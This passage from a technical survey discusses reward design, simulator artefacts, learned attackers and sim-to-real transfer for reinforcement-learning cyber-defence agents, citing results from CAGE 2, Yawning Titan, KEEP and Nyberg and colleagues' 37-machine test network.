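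If a step lasts 30 seconds, 14 days is 40,320 steps, or about 400 CAGE 2 episodes of 100 steps. Some parts of an attack are much faster. Security Point Break's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a news article on the same findings, reports that the median time between a break-in and the handover to a second group of attackers fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, which is less than one step. An agent that acts every 30 seconds would be too slow to respond before the handover, and 100-step training episodes would never cover a typical dwell time.

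Dwell time would also make a poor reward, because it can be measured only for intrusions that someone finds. Suppose ten intruders enter a network. Defender A finds five after one day and the other five after 30 days, for a median dwell time of 15.5 days. Defender B finds the same five after one day and never finds the rest, so its median is one day. With a reward for low median dwell time, B would score higher than A.

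Response time has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't measure the disruption from false positives. Suppose a network produces 100 alerts a day, two of them genuine, and an agent isolates a machine within a minute of every alert. The response time is excellent, but if each isolation lasts an hour, staff lose 98 machine-hours a day to false positives, and somebody has to review and reverse each isolation.

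### Simulator details that become part of the goal

A simulator's rules affect what the agent learns even when nobody meant them as part of the reward. For example, *Defending the unknown* (Acuto, Maskell and D., 2023) started every training episode in Yawning Titan with all nodes clean. The attacker won by taking over 80% of the network, and the defender won by lasting 500 steps. Winning or losing changed the score by 100 points. A defender that had lost 79 of 100 nodes at step 500 therefore received the same bonus as one that had lost none. Hicks and colleagues advise designers to justify a fixed episode length instead of adopting one by default, because a fixed length hides later consequences and favours short-term wins.

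Observations can contain information that a real defender would never have. The workshop participants called these "magic" observations. One example is Yawning Titan's direct reading of whether each node is compromised. An agent trained with this reading never has to learn when to trust an alert.

A simulator without users omits the disruption that downtime causes them, the false alerts they trigger and the ways they interfere with the defence. In Nyberg and colleagues' network, the chance of a false alert for each type of attack step on each asset was 1.7% per time step without simulated staff and 3.3% with them. In an early version, the simulated staff also switched machines back on after the defender had shut them down. The researchers disabled this behaviour, although they considered it realistic for careless users.

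Software errors in a simulator can also change what an agent is rewarded for. Besides the faults in CAGE 2's penalties and alerts, Emerson and colleagues found a decoy that could not be removed from a host, and hosts that resisted exploits that should have worked. An agent trained on this code could learn to neglect a host because the simulated attack on it always fails, which would be dangerous on a real network.

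### Attackers that learn

Testing against fixed attackers can make a defender look much stronger than it is. Potteiger and colleagues trained new attackers against CARDIFF, the winning CAGE 2 defender, which had learned to defend against the scripted attackers B-line and Meander. In their tests, neither scripted attacker ever disrupted the operational server. The best learned attacker disrupted it in 66% of steps on the original network, without being given any new abilities.

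Whether this weakness appeared depended on the attacker's own reward. When Potteiger and colleagues trained an attacker on the standard CAGE 2 penalties, leaving out the one for restores, it succeeded in only 3% of steps. The much stronger attackers trained on a reward that replaced those penalties with points for progress through the stages of an attack. A defender can therefore pass a test against a learning attacker because that attacker had a poor reward.

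A CAGE 2 version of KEEP, which represents the network as a graph, was more robust. No learned attacker disrupted the server until Potteiger and colleagues gave the attackers two new actions, one that floods a machine with traffic and a stealthy exploit that the defender detects 10% of the time instead of 95%. They then retrained KEEP against the learned attackers as well as B-line and Meander. The table gives KEEP's average reward against the learned attackers and, in brackets, the share of steps in which they disrupted the server.

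| Attacker's new actions | KEEP before retraining | KEEP after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | −42.1 (0%) | −35.9 (0%) |
| Flooding | −392.4 (43%) | −21.3 (0%) |
| Stealthy exploit | −757.5 (71%) | −55.2 (8%) |
| Both | −894.1 (63%) | −39.7 (0%) |

Retraining worked well, with a loss of at most 10 points against B-line and 5 against Meander. However, the test used the same learned attackers as the retraining, so it does not show how KEEP would do against a new one.

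### Trained in a simulator, tested on 37 virtual machines

The most detailed evidence on transfer comes from Nyberg and colleagues' Swedish test network. They trained two agents in a simulator for 2 million steps, with varied attackers, entry points and network layouts. One agent trained with perfect alerts, and the other with noisy alerts that had a 1% rate of false alerts and a 1% rate of missed ones. Both agents process the network as a set of related objects, so they can handle added or removed machines without retraining.

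The researchers then ran 134 two-hour episodes on 37 virtual machines with real operating systems and monitoring software. Every 30 seconds, the defender could shut down a machine, cut it off from other parts of the network or wait. Lore followed either the "Guided" plan, which took a direct route to the payroll server, or the "Exploratory" plan, which wandered more widely.

The cost function came from ratings of each machine's confidentiality, integrity and availability from 1 to 5. At every step, the penalty for a compromised machine is the sum of its confidentiality and integrity ratings. The penalty for a machine that the defender has shut down is its availability rating, and the penalty for one it has cut off is half that rating. The payroll server's penalty is 7 points per step when compromised, 5 when shut down and 2.5 when cut off. A file server's penalty is 4 whether it is compromised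 or shut down, so shutting it down is worthwhile only if that protects other machines.

Mistakes led to large penalties because the agents had no action for turning a machine back on. Two hours contain 240 steps, so shutting down a healthy payroll server at the start adds about 1,200 penalty points.

These are the average costs with simulated staff present, where lower is better. The "alert rule" responds to every sign of an attack. Five people with log analysis experience also tried the task, two against Exploratory and three against Guided.

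| Defender | Exploratory: attack | Exploratory: defence | Exploratory: total | Guided: attack | Guided: defence | Guided: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 |
| Alert rule | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 |
| Agent trained without noise | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 |
| Agent trained with noise | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 |
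| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 |

Of the automated defenders, the agent trained without noise limited the attack best but performed worst overall. It halved the attack cost against Guided, but the downtime it caused added four times the cost of the attack with no defence. Judged only by how well it contained the attacker, it would have looked like the best agent to deploy.

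Against the Guided attacker, doing nothing beat every automated defender and matched the human defenders. Guided took few valuable machines, so a defender had little to save. On these averages, the harm from attacks would have to be weighted about 3.4 times as heavily for the agent trained with noise to beat no defence. Without simulated staff, a factor of 1.25 would be enough. Much of the agent's penalty therefore came from reacting to the ordinary activity of staff.

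Training with noise cut the defence cost by more than half against both attackers. The simulator's 1% false-alert rate was well below the 3.3% that the researchers measured with staff present. A more realistic rate might have made the agent even more careful, but they did not test this. The five human volunteers did best overall because they rarely acted on false alerts, though such a small group gives only a rough idea of human performance.

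The experiment also shows how easily measurements can go wrong outside a simulator. In some early rounds, a fault stopped Lore from attacking properly, and the researchers credited the defenders with blocking its attacks. They discovered the fault only when they compared the results with those of a defender that did nothing. After that, they ran Lore without a defender at the start of every day to check that its attacks worked.

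Another fault was that the action that cuts a machine off at first also stopped it from sending alerts to the defender. A reward based on alerts would have scored this as a perfect response, because all signs of the attacker disappeared. Nyberg and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the attack cost from Lore's own log, which works like the ground truth score in a simulator, but a company under real attack has no such log.

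### Training without a simulator

Du and Kiekintveld tried to avoid the transfer problem by training directly on their eight virtual machines, which run real services alongside scripted users. Each step takes 5 seconds, so even eight copies of the network running in parallel can complete at most about 4,100 episodes of 100 steps in three days. That is roughly a tenth of the experience that Le and Stadler used in CAGE 2.

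To make better use of this experience, the system trains a world model, a neural network that predicts the next observation and reward. The agent then trains mostly on these predictions. It lost an average of 48 points against the cautious attacker and 38 against the bold one. Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, lost 102 and 76 with the same training time.

This narrows the virtualisation gap but does not solve the labelling problem. The reward penalises compromise, escalation and data theft, which the defender cannot observe directly, so the testbed has to report them. The system also learns to predict the attacker's next move from a record of what the attacker did. It needs that record only during training, but a company training an agent on its own live network would have neither the record nor the reward.

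### Other evidence on transfer

Few other studies give numbers. Du and Kiekintveld cite the original report on CybORG, the software behind the CAGE gyms, which found a 66% success rate for policies moved from its simulator to a matching emulator. Other researchers cannot easily repeat that test. According to *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks*, the public release contains only the simulator, and CybORG's developers have stopped work on the emulator.

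In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) moved attack agents between four cyber platforms without retraining. The agents lost no performance between closely matched platforms. In a harder case, their win rate fell from 60.5% in the original simulator to 45.2% in the new one. The drop may be larger or smaller for defensive agents, since they depend on alerts and have to avoid disrupting users.

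Acuto and colleagues tested Yawning Titan defenders on altered networks. Starting with some nodes already compromised or isolated usually made no measurable difference to the score. The University of Liverpool's *Initial Study of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cyber-security Simulations*, which appears to describe the same work, reports minimal loss of performance on unfamiliar networks. But the scores are hard to interpret. PPO agents finished training on a 100-node network with scores between −100 and −120, but averaged about −2,000 when tested on the same network. On large networks, the defender still won many episodes after slowing the attacker with actions that carried high penalties, such as adding decoy nodes, so a low score could mean either that the defender lost the network or that it won using such actions.

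Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, which ran from March 2022 to March 2025, went further towards real equipment. Its teams trained agents in a simulator called PrimAITE and moved the best one to PalisAIDE, a more realistic environment with virtual machines and hardware. Hicks and colleagues report that the transfer had some success but took significant engineering effort. QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* describes the independent evaluation, which found that the two environments were configured differently and suggested that more varied training would make the agents more robust. QinetiQ's account gives no scores, so how much performance the agent lost in the transfer is unknown.

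The evaluators' measure is useful even without the scores. They measured how far users of a military network could complete their missions under four conditions: with no attack and no defender, under attack, after the defender's attempt to recover, and with the defender running but no attack. The last condition directly measures the harm a defender does through false positives. A reward built on mission success would still need a simulator or a controlled exercise, because nobody can observe how the same mission would have gone without the defender.

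The same programme also demonstrated autonomous defence on a representative military industrial control system, according to Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025). Frazer-Nash, which led this part of the research, calls the demonstration a world first but gives no results either.

An agent that works on one network may not work on another. Oesch and colleagues noted in 2024 that organisations may differ in their data, network layout and goals, so moving an agent between them could require substantial retraining. They also wrote that autonomous cyber agents were not yet in practical use. Rule-based tools already automate some responses, but learning when to act is much harder. In September 2026, Nyberg and colleagues still considered their agents far from practical for a real organisation, mainly because the agents reacted to so many false alerts.
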